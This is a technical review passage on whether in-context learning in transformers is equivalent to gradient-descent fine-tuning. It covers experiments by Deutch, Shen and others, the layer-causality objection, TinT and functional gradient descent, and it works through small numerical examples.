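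| Average | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the trained model does no better on average than the untrained one. This is probably the most damaging result for the implicit fine-tuning view, since the layer passes these outputs on to the rest of the network.

The results for attention maps are less clear-cut. The trained model has the higher average, mostly because of SST5, although Deutch and colleagues summarise their results as showing that untrained models match or exceed trained ones. The comparison also omits AGNews, where the trained model scored highest on both measures. Training seems to make prompting and fine-tuning shift attention in somewhat similar ways, at least on some tasks.

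Deutch and colleagues also point out that these measures compare prompting and fine-tuning layer by layer, so a looser correspondence, in which only some layers take gradient steps, could still score poorly. They suspect that layer causality explains part of the mismatch, and a fine-tuning rule that respects it raised both corrected averages.

### LLaMA-7B trained to convergence

Shen and colleagues studied the question by looking at the model's predictions. They doubt that results for constructed or regression-trained transformers are good evidence about in-context learning that emerges from pretraining on text.

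Besides arguing that real weight matrices have too few zeros, they object that von Oswald and colleagues' construction divides by the number of demonstrations, which varies between prompts while the weights stay fixed. But a softmax head averages over the tokens it attends to, so it could supply roughly the right factor however many demonstrations there are.

Their more useful observation is that the weights of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. A successful account therefore has to cover a range of weight settings rather than a single construction.

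For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE, which, like CB, tests whether one statement follows from another. They compared the prompted model with versions fine-tuned on the same examples for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at four learning rates. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, and the loss was computed only on the labels.

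To compare two predictions, they counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens appeared in both. Prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. A second measure, which also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens, showed the same gap. The gap did not change much with model size, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) to LLaMA-7B.

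Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, using different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Most pairs had little overlap, apart from very early checkpoints. They take this as a sign that gradient descent changes a model more drastically than prompting does. But it also weakens the main result, because if two runs of gradient descent on the same examples give such different predictions, low overlap with prompting cannot show that prompting is not gradient descent.

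Accuracy provides clearer evidence of a difference. Prompting improved faster than fine-tuning as the number of demonstrations grew, and fine-tuning needed far more examples to reach comparable accuracy:

| Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

The scores on SST-2 and RTE with eight examples are below the 50% that guessing between the two labels would give. This is possible because the model had to rank the correct label above every other token in its vocabulary. (The result for CB is odd, since Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for that dataset.)

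With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning matched the accuracy of prompting on every dataset, but it was a different version for each dataset. Prompting also gained more from a second demonstration than fine-tuning did.

These results do not directly contradict Dai and colleagues, who proposed that prompting resembles a single pass of fine-tuning, with one step per example. Shen and colleagues compared prompting with 200 epochs of fine-tuning. A model with 7 billion weights can memorise eight labels long before epoch 200, and Shen and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's poor accuracy to overfitting. Their results show that prompting does not resemble fine-tuning to convergence.

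Shen and colleagues also tried to test the claim about implicit models by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer, and they found similar gaps. The value matrix does contain the implicit model's starting weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. But that construction lowers the implicit model's squared error, while the experiment lowered the language model's loss on the label, so the experiment hardly tests the claim.

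### The order of the demonstrations

If prompting and fine-tuning are the same algorithm, reordering the demonstrations must affect both in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order has no effect. Order does affect the output of prompted models, so Shen and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot be this kind of gradient descent.

Deutch and colleagues reply that this applies only to updates on the full batch. Dai and colleagues took one step per example, and the result of such steps depends on their order. Suppose two demonstrations have the same input, 1, but different labels, 2 and 4, and the model is again $\hat y = wx$ with $w$ starting at 0. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the first example takes $w$ to 1, and a step on the second takes it to 2.5. In the reverse order, $w$ goes to 2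 and stays there.

Shen and colleagues anticipated this and also measured the effect with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates on a few examples at a time, and with Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They put eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and added up how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied. LLaMA-7B was much more sensitive to order when prompted than when fine-tuned with either method. They found the same with other batch sizes and with GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

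This is a real difference, but the training schedule may explain much of it. Shen and colleagues report that sensitivity fell as fine-tuning continued, and they measured it every 20 epochs, so none of their measurements corresponds to a single pass. The learning rate also matters. In the example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the difference between the two orders from 0.5 to 0.02, because the effect grows with the square of the rate. The highest rate Shen and colleagues used was 0.0005, while Dai and colleagues chose 0.2 for AGNews. These rates are not directly comparable because the models differ, but a test of the original claim would need to train the model for one pass, at the rate that works best for one pass.

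The argument from order does not refute gradient descent on an implicit model either. In a GPT-style network, each demonstration attends only to itself and earlier ones, so even von Oswald and colleagues' construction depends on order. For the two conflicting demonstrations, with the same learning rate of 0.5 but the loss now taken as a sum, two layers give a weight of 4 in one order and 3.5 in the other.

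### Comparisons in newer models

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) repeated the comparison of internal activations in more recent models, from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families, with 16 to 36 layers. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the demonstrations until convergence and recorded the attention outputs at the answer tokens. The activations produced by prompting did not align with those produced by fine-tuning. The mismatch was greatest in the middle layers, where the researchers expect the model to process the demonstrations as a whole.

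Mishra and colleagues compared activations rather than changes from the original model. Both versions inherit features from the original model that should raise their similarity, so the low values are hard to dismiss as a flaw in the measure. But they too fine-tuned to convergence, and they changed the query, key and output matrices but not the value matrices.

Prompting and fine-tuning also differed in how confident the predictions were. With four AGNews demonstrations, Qwen3-4B was about equally accurate under prompting (30.0%) and fine-tuning (27.9%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 under prompting and 0.52 under fine-tuning. We would expect repeated training on four labels to cause overconfidence, so the difference may reflect the number of training passes more than the mechanism.

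An earlier study, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), compared few-shot prompting and fine-tuning at matched accuracy, which removes one source of difference between them. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, recording the vector at the last token of each question and looking for clusters in every layer. With five demonstrations, the early layers of Llama3-8b grouped the questions by subject. In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Fine-tuning had little of this effect. It instead made the later layers group the questions more clearly by answer.

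If a prompt had the same effect as fine-tuning at each layer, we would expect the two to reorganise the same layers. Part of the contrast may come from the data, though. The demonstrations were relevant to the question, so they revealed its subject, while the fine-tuning set mixed all subjects.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, came closer to the single pass of Dai and colleagues by training Llama 3.2 1B on a text for one gradient step, then asking about the text without including it in the prompt. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 47.3% after the gradient step and 87.7% with the passage in the prompt. On a task of continuing Wikipedia articles, it was 29.1% after the step and 43.0% with the preceding text in the prompt. These texts contain information rather than labelled demonstrations, so the experiment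 is not a direct test of in-context learning. Still, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning appeared after only one step, so it does not come only from training for too long.

Fine-tuning sometimes does better than prompting. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 models artificial languages defined by random-looking grammars of digits or letters. They scored how well each model's loss separated valid strings from strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With enough examples, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 examples averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the model family. Prompting worked worst when the language used tokens that were rare in pretraining, while the choice of tokens affected fine-tuning much less.

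Ghosh and colleagues also correlated the losses of the prompted and fine-tuned models on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that similar strings are difficult for both methods at first, and that the methods then learn in different ways. The shared starting point may explain much of this pattern. With no examples, the two models are identical and the correlation is 1, so almost any two methods would look similar at first and then diverge. Subtracting the original model's loss from both, as Deutch and colleagues did for attention maps, would be a better test.

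*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) is more relevant to the claim about implicit models because it compared prompting with separate classifiers trained on the same demonstrations. Across three language models and six datasets, the prompted predictions were closer on average to those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar demonstrations, than to those of logistic regression trained by gradient descent. But a linear model that has taken one gradient step from zero also predicts by adding up the labels, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. This result may therefore be evidence against many steps of gradient descent but not against one.

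### Weight changes that do reproduce a prompt

Some weight change could still have the effect of a prompt. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact construction of Dherin and colleagues to models with several layers and to the designs of current language models. The change to each feed-forward matrix has rank one, so it alters the matrix's response to a single direction of input.

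However, the weight change depends on the token that the model is processing, so it has to be recomputed for every token and every query, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all of them. Computing the change also requires first running the model with the prompt. The theorem therefore provides a weight update with the right effect, but no reason to think that gradient descent on the demonstrations would produce it.

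Mishra and colleagues looked for a single set of weights that works for all queries. They trained models to reproduce the original model's activations with demonstrations in the prompt, but without being given the demonstrations. On SST2 with four examples, Qwen3-4B reached 82.7% accuracy after this training, compared with 85.4% for prompting and 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. So gradient descent can find weights that roughly imitate a prompt when the training target is the prompted activations instead of the correct labels.

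The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost perpendicular to those from this imitation training. Mishra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on labels alone practically cannot reach the same solutions. The comparison lacks a baseline. Each change spans at most eight directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two random changes of that kind would overlap by less than 1%, and two ordinary fine-tuning runs might not overlap much more.

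Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed the starting weights. They trained the model so that a single gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. A variant trained on the correct answers instead of the prompted model's predictions gave very similar results. In that variant, accuracy on SQuAD after one step rose from 47.3% to 58.6%, and to 72.0% when the step changed only a small set of added weights. Both are well below the 87.7% that prompting achieves. If pretraining had already made a prompt equivalent to a gradient step on the model's weights, one step would have matched prompting without this extra training.

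## The objection from the order of layers

The evidence against the implicit fine-tuning view so far comes from measurements, which depend on the choice of models, tasks and learning rates. Deutch and colleagues also raise layer causality as an objection that would apply to any transformer. A prompt's effect on an attention layer's output depends only on the layers below, while the effect of fine-tuning also depends on the layers above.

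The objection rests on two differences between fine-tuning and prompting. The more serious one is that fine-tuning uses information from the upper layers that a forward pass lacks. The other is that fine-tuning changes all the layers at once, while a prompt takes effect layer by layer.

### Information from the layers above

Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that its output is $w_2 w_1 x$. The input $x$ is 1, the target $y$ is 5, $w_1$ is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. A gradient step then adds this to $w_1$:

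$$\eta\,(y - w_2 w_1 x)\,w_2\,x$$

If $w_2$ is 3, the output is 3 and the error is 2, so the step is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = +0.6. If $w_2$ is −3, the output is −3 and the error is 8, so the step is 0.1 × 8 × (−3) = −2.4.

Both steps move the output toward the target, from 3 to 4.8 in one network and from −3 to 4.2 in the other. But adding 0.6 to $w_1$ in the network with the negative $w_2$ would move its output to −4.8, further from the target. The first layer receives the same input in both networks and passes on the same number, 1. No formula that uses only this information can give +0.6 in one case and −2.4 in the other, even if it also includes the target. Computing the gradient also requires $w_2$, both to find the error and to turn the error at the output into an error signal for the first layer.

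The same problem affects the value vectors that Dai and colleagues call meta-gradients. Replacing layers 6 to 24 of a language model would not change the value vectors in layer 5, because they depend only on the prompt, the lower layers and layer 5's own value matrix. It would generally change the fine-tuning gradient for layer 5. Dai and colleagues mention that in-context learning produces its updates by forward computation and fine-tuning by backpropagation, and they call this the main difference between the two. They seem to think both methods can produce the same kind of update, but in this example the forward computation at layer 5 can't produce the right one, because that update depends on layers the computation hasn't reached.

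The objection holds even though the demonstrations come before the query in the prompt. When a GPT-style model reaches the query, it may already have computed its top-layer output for every demonstration token. But at the query position, layer 5, for example, attends only to the demonstrations' vectors as they enter layer 5, so it cannot use anything the higher layers computed for them. The model's final output can reach the lower layers only when the model generates text and reads it back as new tokens. This does not happen with the demonstrations in an ordinary few-shot prompt, because the user supplies them.

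### Updating all the layers at once

Fine-tuning computes the updates for all layers at the old weights and then applies them together. In the example with $w_2 = 3$, the update to $w_2$ is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and the two updates together change the output to 1.6 × 3.2 = 5.12.

In a prompt, layer 2 receives tokens that layer 1 has already changed. In the example, this corresponds to changing $w_1$ before computing the step on $w_2$. After that change, the output is 4.8 and the error is 0.2, so the step on $w_2$ shrinks to 0.032.

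| | $w_2 = 3$ | $w_2 = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step on $w_1$ | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Step on $w_2$, computed at the old weights | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Output after updating both together | 5.12 | 3.08 |
| Step on $w_2$, computed after $w_1$ has changed | +0.032 | −0.112 |
| Output after updating one at a time | 4.85 | 4.36 |

In the network with the negative $w_2$, the timing even reverses the sign of the second layer's step, because that layer's input has changed from 1 to −1.4.

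Timing alone is a fairly weak objection, though. Updating one layer at a time is still a form of gradient descent, and researchers could compare prompting with that instead. The fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues is also closer to prompting in its timing than the objection suggests, because it takes one step per demonstration. By the second demonstration, layer 2 receives its input from a layer 1 whose weights already reflect the first. Similarly, in a GPT-style prompt, the second demonstration attends to the first in layer 1 before it enters layer 2. The remaining difference is that fine-tuning updates all the layers at once for each demonstration.

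### The zero-shot matrix above the first layer

The changes that lower layers make also affect how to read Dai and colleagues' split of a head's output into a zero-shot part, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q$, and an update, $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}\,q$. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^\top$ depends on $X$, whose columns are the vectors of the query text as they enter the layer. In layer 1 these are the original token vectors, which are normally the same with and without demonstrations. (They differ even there if the model encodes absolute positions, because the demonstrations push the query text further along.)

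From layer 2 on, $X$ also contains whatever the query text picked up from the demonstrations in the layers below. So does $q$, which the head computes from the same residual stream. Let a superscript 0 mark quantities from a run without demonstrations and $C$ those from a run with them. The real change in the head's output is

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}\,q^{C} + \left(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}^{C}\,q^{C} - W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}^{0}\,q^{0}\right)$$

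The part in brackets is zero in layer 1 but generally not above it, and it can be large. Suppose every vector is a single number and every weight matrix is 1. Without demonstrations, the query text is one token with the value 1, and $q$ is also 1, so the head's output is 1. With demonstrations, suppose layer 1 has raised both numbers to 1.5, and layer 2 also attends to a demonstration token with the value 1. The matrix called zero-shot is now 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and contributes 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.375 to the output. The update $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, which comes from the demonstration token, contributes another 1.5. The output has therefore risen from 1 to 4.875, and the update accounts for less than half of the increase.

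Above the first layer, then, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ describes a layer on top of others that have already responded to the demonstrations, rather than the model before it has seen any. The exact weight updates of Dherin and colleagues need the same qualification. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends these updates from the first layer to any later one by treating the later layer's inputs as "refined" versions of the original context and query. Its equation removes the refined context but keeps the refined query, so neither side describes a zero-shot run.

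The split into old weights and an update does make sense if one installs the updates from the bottom layer up. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu et al., 2024) proves this for linear attention. Its procedure passes the demonstrations through the network one layer at a time. At each attention layer, it multiplies the demonstrations' keys by their corresponding values, sums the products, and stores the sum as a permanent extra term that works for every query. This sum is $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ in a different notation. When a query later arrives without demonstrations, the term in layer 1 changes it just as the demonstrations would have, so layer 2 receives the right input for its own term.

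Chen and colleagues tested a 12-layer linear transformer on strings of letters. Within each string, each trigger letter was always followed by its own partner letter, and the model had to learn these pairs from the context. It predicted 99.95% of the partners correctly with the context in the prompt and 2.23% without it. After the conversion, it predicted 99.95% correctly without the context.

So a prompt can act as a weight update at every layer without any information from later layers. But Chen and colleagues' procedure involves no loss or error, and it would store the keys and values of any text. Layer causality does prevent the update, in general, from being the fine-tuning gradient.

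Chen and colleagues also show that the existing key and value matrices, which Dai and colleagues fine-tuned, cannot in general absorb the extra term. If the vectors of the query text were all zero, $W_V X (W_K X)^\top$ would be zero for any choice of the two matrices, but the extra term would not be. No choice of matrices can therefore match the term exactly for every possible query, though an approximate match on real text remains possible.

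Layer causality does not clearly predict which layers of a real model should come closest to fine-tuning. The missing information from higher layers matters most in the lower layers, since the top layer's gradient depends on other layers' weights only through its input and the output it helps to produce. But changes inherited from below build up towards the top. In the layer-by-layer scores of Deutch and colleagues, the attention maps of the prompted and fine-tuned models become less similar from layer 18 upwards, whereas we would expect them to become more similar if the missing information were the only problem.

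### The accounts that survive

The objection seems decisive against the implicit fine-tuning view, taken literally. It does not affect the step-per-layer view, because the gradient of a linear implicit model contains no weights from higher layers. In the example, a linear implicit model would have only the weight $w_1$ and the output $w_1 x$. The error would be 4 and the step 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4, which a layer can compute from the input, the target and the current prediction. Deutch and colleagues accept this and describe layer causality as "often trivially satisfied" in work on synthetic tasks.

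The timing helps the step-per-layer view, since each layer has to work on the residuals that the previous layer left in the label slots. The objection also fails against momentum and second-order methods. Besides the gradient, momentum needs earlier updates and second-order methods need the curvature, which a transformer can compute for a linear model from the inputs in the prompt.

The two meanings of "gradient descent" coincide in one special case, which Dherin and colleagues consider: a linear attention layer followed by a single linear layer that outputs the prediction. With suitable attention weights, the demonstrations have exactly the same effect as one gradient step on their squared error, and the weights that this step would change are the transformer's own. Layer causality doesn't prevent this because there is no layer above the one that the step would change. If there were, the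 correct step would again depend on the weights of the layer above.

### Lower layers that anticipate the upper ones

A defender of the implicit fine-tuning view could reply that the upper layers' weights stay fixed after pretraining, so training could have adapted the lower layers to them. If $w_2$ is always 3, the first layer could have the factor 3 built into its own weights.

This deals with only one of the two uses of $w_2$. The factor that turns an output error into an error signal may be fixed, but the error itself changes with every prompt. With a target of 1 instead of 5, the right step on $w_1$ would be −0.6 instead of +0.6. To find the error, the first layer would have to compute what the upper layers will output. That takes one multiplication in the example, but in a language model, layer 5 would have to reproduce the work of layers 6 to 24, and if it could, the model would hardly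 need those layers. Real layers are also nonlinear, so the conversion factor varies with the prompt too.

A layer could more easily obtain a rough substitute for the error. Deutch and colleagues cite earlier findings that intermediate layers can often predict the next token reasonably well, so a layer might use the error of its own prediction instead of the error of the final prediction. But that would be a different learning rule, layer-causal gradient descent, and its updates need not resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning.

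### A backward pass inside a forward pass

Backpropagation starts at a network's top layer and ends at its bottom layer, but a larger network can carry out the same calculations in a forward pass, using its own layers from bottom to top. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer called TinT that trains a smaller transformer during a single forward pass. TinT runs the small model on the training text, computes the small model's error signals from its top layer to its bottom layer, updates its weights, and then runs the updated model on the test text.

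TinT cannot change its own weights during the forward pass, so it keeps the small model's weights in its activations, on extra tokens at the start of the input. Attention can read those weights at any layer, which solves the problem of missing information. If the small model were the two-weight network above, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, one layer of TinT could compute the output of 3, a higher layer could multiply the error of 2 by $w_2$, and a still higher layer could use the new $w_1$ of 1.6.

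TinT needs 1.2 billion weights to train OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. These are divided about equally among the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. For a model with 2.7 billion weights, TinT needs 21.8 billion. Each further gradient step requires more layers.

Even these sizes depend on shortcuts. In attention layers, TinT sends error signals back only through the values, not the queries or keys, and updates only the value matrices. For layer normalisation, it adds a small multiple of the error signal to the layer's input and measures how much the output changes. This forward calculation approximates the backward signal because the layer's matrix of derivatives is symmetric. The method does not work for most other layers, whose matrices are not symmetric.

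The approximate gradients work well enough. Panigrahi and colleagues compared several ways of using 32 labelled examples on seven classification tasks:

| Model and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M, no examples | 68.6% |
| OPT-125M, examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| OPT-125M, fine-tuned on the examples | 74.6% |
| TinT, training OPT-125M internally | 76.4% |
| OPT-1.3B, examples in the prompt | 75.3% |

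OPT-125M itself is a counterexample to any general equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning, since the same examples raised its accuracy as training data and lowered it as a prompt. (Very small models are often poor at in-context learning, so this says less about large ones.)

Panigrahi and colleagues find it more intriguing that TinT performs about as well as OPT-1.3B, an ordinary model of similar size. They suggest we may be able to understand existing models as simulating smaller ones. The similar averages are weak evidence for this, because the results on individual tasks differ a lot. TinT scored 73.7% on SST2, compared with 89.8% for OPT-1.3B, and 82.3% on Subj, compared with 74.2%.

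TinT does prove that a transformer can backpropagate through a smaller model even though information flows upward through its own layers. But this supports a version of the first claim, with a transformer as the implicit model, and does not answer the objection to the implicit fine-tuning view. The gradient is taken with respect to the small model's weights, and TinT's own weights only carry out the calculation. A transformer could not use the same construction on a full copy of itself, because two forward passes and a backward pass through the copy would take more layers than it has.

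TinT also relies on things that ordinary language models lack. Its input includes a second model's weights. Its training tokens can also attend to later tokens, which GPT-style models block. TinT needs this because each token's label is the next token. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives limited insight into existing pretrained models, and Deutch and colleagues knew of no indication that real models do anything like what TinT does.

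### Similar outputs from different updates

One could also defend the implicit fine-tuning view by dropping the requirement that the updates match in each layer, since different weight changes can have the same effect. In the two-weight example, either raising $w_1$ from 1 to 1.6 or raising $w_2$ from 3 to 4.8 gives an output of 4.8.

A full language model allows far more freedom in choosing the weight changes. Goldwaser and colleagues compute a change for each layer in turn, starting at the bottom, so that the layer's output without the prompt matches its output in the prompted model. They then pass this output to the next layer, so no step uses information from the layers above. In tests with Google's language model Gemma 3, the altered model generated the same text without the prompt as the original did with it. But they note that infinitely many other changes would have the same effect,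 and that in theory a change to the final layer alone would be enough.

The reply is correct, but accepting it means dropping most of the original claim. Without a gradient mechanism at each layer, the only claim left is that prompted and fine-tuned models behave alike, and any two methods that learn the same task will behave alike to some extent. Anyone defending even this weaker claim still has to explain why prompting was so much more accurate than fine-tuning in Dai and colleagues' own experiments.

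## Update rules that need no backward pass

Layer causality rules out the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as a literal description of what a prompt does at each layer. Other weight updates are still possible if each layer's update depends only on that layer and the ones below it. Several proposals meet this restriction, but for most of them it is hard to say what the update improves.

### A separate loss at every layer

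Deutch and colleagues tried to repair the implicit fine-tuning view while changing it as little as possible. Their rule, layer-causal gradient descent, gives every layer its own loss. To compute a layer's loss, they apply the model's final layer normalisation and output matrix to the vector at that layer and treat the result, called a layer readout, as a prediction of the next token. If the readout at layer 5 gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the loss at layer 5 is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6.

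With ordinary backpropagation, the loss at layer 6 would still change the weights of layer 5. Deutch and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which leaves the forward pass unchanged but makes backpropagation treat a layer's input as a constant. Layer 5 then learns only from its own loss. The readout stays fixed, while every layer takes a gradient step after each token and uses its new weights from the next token on.

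The two-weight network with output $w_2 w_1 x$, input 1, target 5 and learning rate 0.1 shows when the layer-causal rule works, assuming the readout takes a layer's output as its prediction. With $w_1 = 1$, the first layer predicts 1, so its error is 4 and its step is +0.4, whatever $w_2$ is. If $w_2$ is 3, ordinary gradient descent would add 0.6 to $w_1$, so the two rules agree on the direction. Together with a step of 0.2 in the second layer, the layer-causal step raises the output from 3 to 4.48. If $w_2$ is −3, ordinary gradient descent would subtract 2.4 from $w_1$, but the layer-causal rule still adds 0.4, and the output moves slightly further from the target, from −3 to −3.08. The rule therefore depends on intermediate outputs having roughly the same meaning as the final output. This is plausible in a transformer, because the upper layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing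 it.

It is less plausible that a forward pass could carry out the rule. Each layer still needs a short backward calculation through its own softmax and readout, and Deutch and colleagues concede that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute the softmax derivative. They kept this step to stay close to ordinary fine-tuning. The rule also uses the next token as its target. A GPT-style model cannot access that token from the current position, so a lower layer would first have to combine each token with the one that follows it.

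Deutch and colleagues compared both rules with prompting, using the model with 1.3 billion weights and their corrected similarity measures:

| Similarity to prompting, averaged over six tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Changes in attention maps | 0.267 | 0.336 |
| Attention maps themselves | 0.435 | 0.283 |

The layer-causal rule comes closer to prompting than ordinary fine-tuning does on both measures of change in five of the six tasks. It averages about 0.17 for attention outputs and 0.32 for changes in attention maps on those five. On AGNews, ordinary fine-tuning scores higher on both outputs (0.18 against 0.13) and map changes (0.50 against 0.43). Untrained models given ordinary fine-tuning reached at most 0.12 for outputs and 0.15 for map changes. Deutch and colleagues report no scores for the layer-causal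 rule on an untrained model, so we can't tell whether the rule would score higher there too.

The layer-causal rule also seems to move the model much further than Dai and colleagues' rule does. Maps that include the original model's attention become less similar when fine-tuning moves the model further, and in the last row the similarity of the raw maps on AGNews falls from 0.48 to 0.12. Deutch and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both rules and found larger gradients under their layer-causal rule, so much larger on Subj that they plotted them on a logarithmic scale. They suspect that the effects of stronger updates could accumulate across layers and tokens. A large update might, for example, erase much of the original attention output. If prompting also replaces part of that output, the two changes would share a direction for this reason alone. The number of steps differs too,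 because Dai and colleagues took one step per demonstration and the layer-causal rule takes one per token. A fair test would match the size of the updates before comparing their directions.

The scores for individual layers only partly fit the causal explanation. We would expect the new rule's advantage to be largest in the lower layers, where ordinary gradients depend most on the layers above. For attention outputs, the new rule is slightly ahead in every layer except 1, 3 and the last. For changes in attention maps, it is ahead in the lower half of the model except at layer 9, but ordinary fine-tuning is substantially ahead from layer 12 to layer 17, a reversal that layer causality alone doesn't predict. From layer 18, both decline together.

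Deutch and colleagues compared the updates of the layer-causal rule directly with those of ordinary fine-tuning, and for most tasks the cosine similarity was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The layer-causal rule is therefore a poor approximation to fine-tuning on most tasks, and its better scores would support a different learning rule rather than the original view. Deutch and colleagues call their results mixed and make no definite claim for or against the layer-causal rule.

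### One layer at a time

Deutch and colleagues liken their rule to the greedy layer-wise training that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2006, which trains a deep network one layer at a time to find a good starting point. In a workshop paper, *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest that in-context learning in a single linear attention layer is equivalent to one gradient step on "a specific dataset", even without special weights. They observe that with several layers it resembles a greedy layer-wise algorithm, and they extend the theory to models in which tokens attend only to earlier ones.

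It's easy to find a dataset that works for any weights, because the layer's own keys and values will do. Take a linear map $M$ that should turn each key $k_i$ into the value $v_i$, with half the summed squared error as the loss. One gradient step from $M = 0$ with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

which is the matrix that linear attention applies to the query. In a stack, layer 1 takes such a step and changes the tokens, and layer 2 then takes its own step on keys and values computed from the changed tokens. No layer goes back to correct a lower one, which is what makes the procedure greedy.

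Because no special weights are required, the targets may be unrelated to the task. The head from the earlier example, with the values 3 and −4 for the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), takes a gradient step towards mapping 1 to 3 and 2 to −4. With a small enough learning rate, the step lowers the error on the head's own dataset but raises the error on the real labels. An engineer who trains a network greedily chooses the loss for each layer. Here pretraining has fixed the matrices that produce the targets, and whether those targets are useful is an open question for every head. The same problem applied to Chen and colleagues' bottom-up conversion of prompts into weights, which works for any text.

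### Gradient descent on a function

Functional gradient descent does have a task loss, and it needs no backward pass through the stack. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the linear implicit model with a function $f$ that can be nonlinear. The loss is the sum of squared errors on the demonstrations. A kernel $K(x, x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are, determines which functions count as close to each other. One gradient step then changes $f$ everywhere at once:

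$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\bigr)\,K(x_i, x)$$

Fine-tuning a deep network needs a backward pass because the loss depends on an early layer's weights only through the layers above it. Gradient descent in function space doesn't need one because it updates the function $f$ directly. The loss depends on $f$ only through its values at the demonstrations, and the derivative with respect to each value is, up to a factor, the prediction error. The kernel then determines how much of the correction at $x_i$ carries over to another input $x$.

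Attention has a counterpart for every part of this formula. The match between keys and queries gives $K(x_i, x)$, the values give the errors, and the residual stream carries what remains of each label to the next layer. If the kernel is the plain dot product, this is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same weights work for any other kernel if attention uses that kernel in place of the dot product.

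A small example shows the gain. Let the demonstrations be (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Linear attention learns nothing from them, because the products of input and label are 1 and −1 and cancel. With the exponential kernel $K(x, x') = e^{xx'}$ and a step size of 0.2, each layer brings the function closer to both labels and also raises its value at a new input, 0:

| Layers | Prediction at 1 and −1 | Prediction at 0 |
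|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.612 |

With more layers, the predictions approach 1 at the demonstrations and 0.648 at 0.

Cheng and colleagues show that 0.648 is the best possible answer if the labels come from a Gaussian process with the same kernel, meaning a random function whose values at two inputs have covariance $K(x, x')$. Computing the best prediction then requires the inverse of the matrix of all kernel values between demonstrations, and repeated steps approach that prediction as plain gradient descent approaches the least-squares solution. Moving to function space doesn't speed up the descent, because a badly conditioned kernel matrix still slows it down. Cheng and colleagues note that with few layers another kind of attention may do better.

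Cheng and colleagues compared four kinds of attention in transformers with up to eight layers, using labels drawn from linear, ReLU and exponential processes (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero). Leaving softmax aside, the attention that matched the process generally had the lowest error. But on exponential data, softmax attention beat exponential attention when there were few layers and many demonstrations. With 14 demonstrations the gap was very small from six layers on, and with only six demonstrations exponential attention was the best from five layers on. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax runs an algorithm that needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently.

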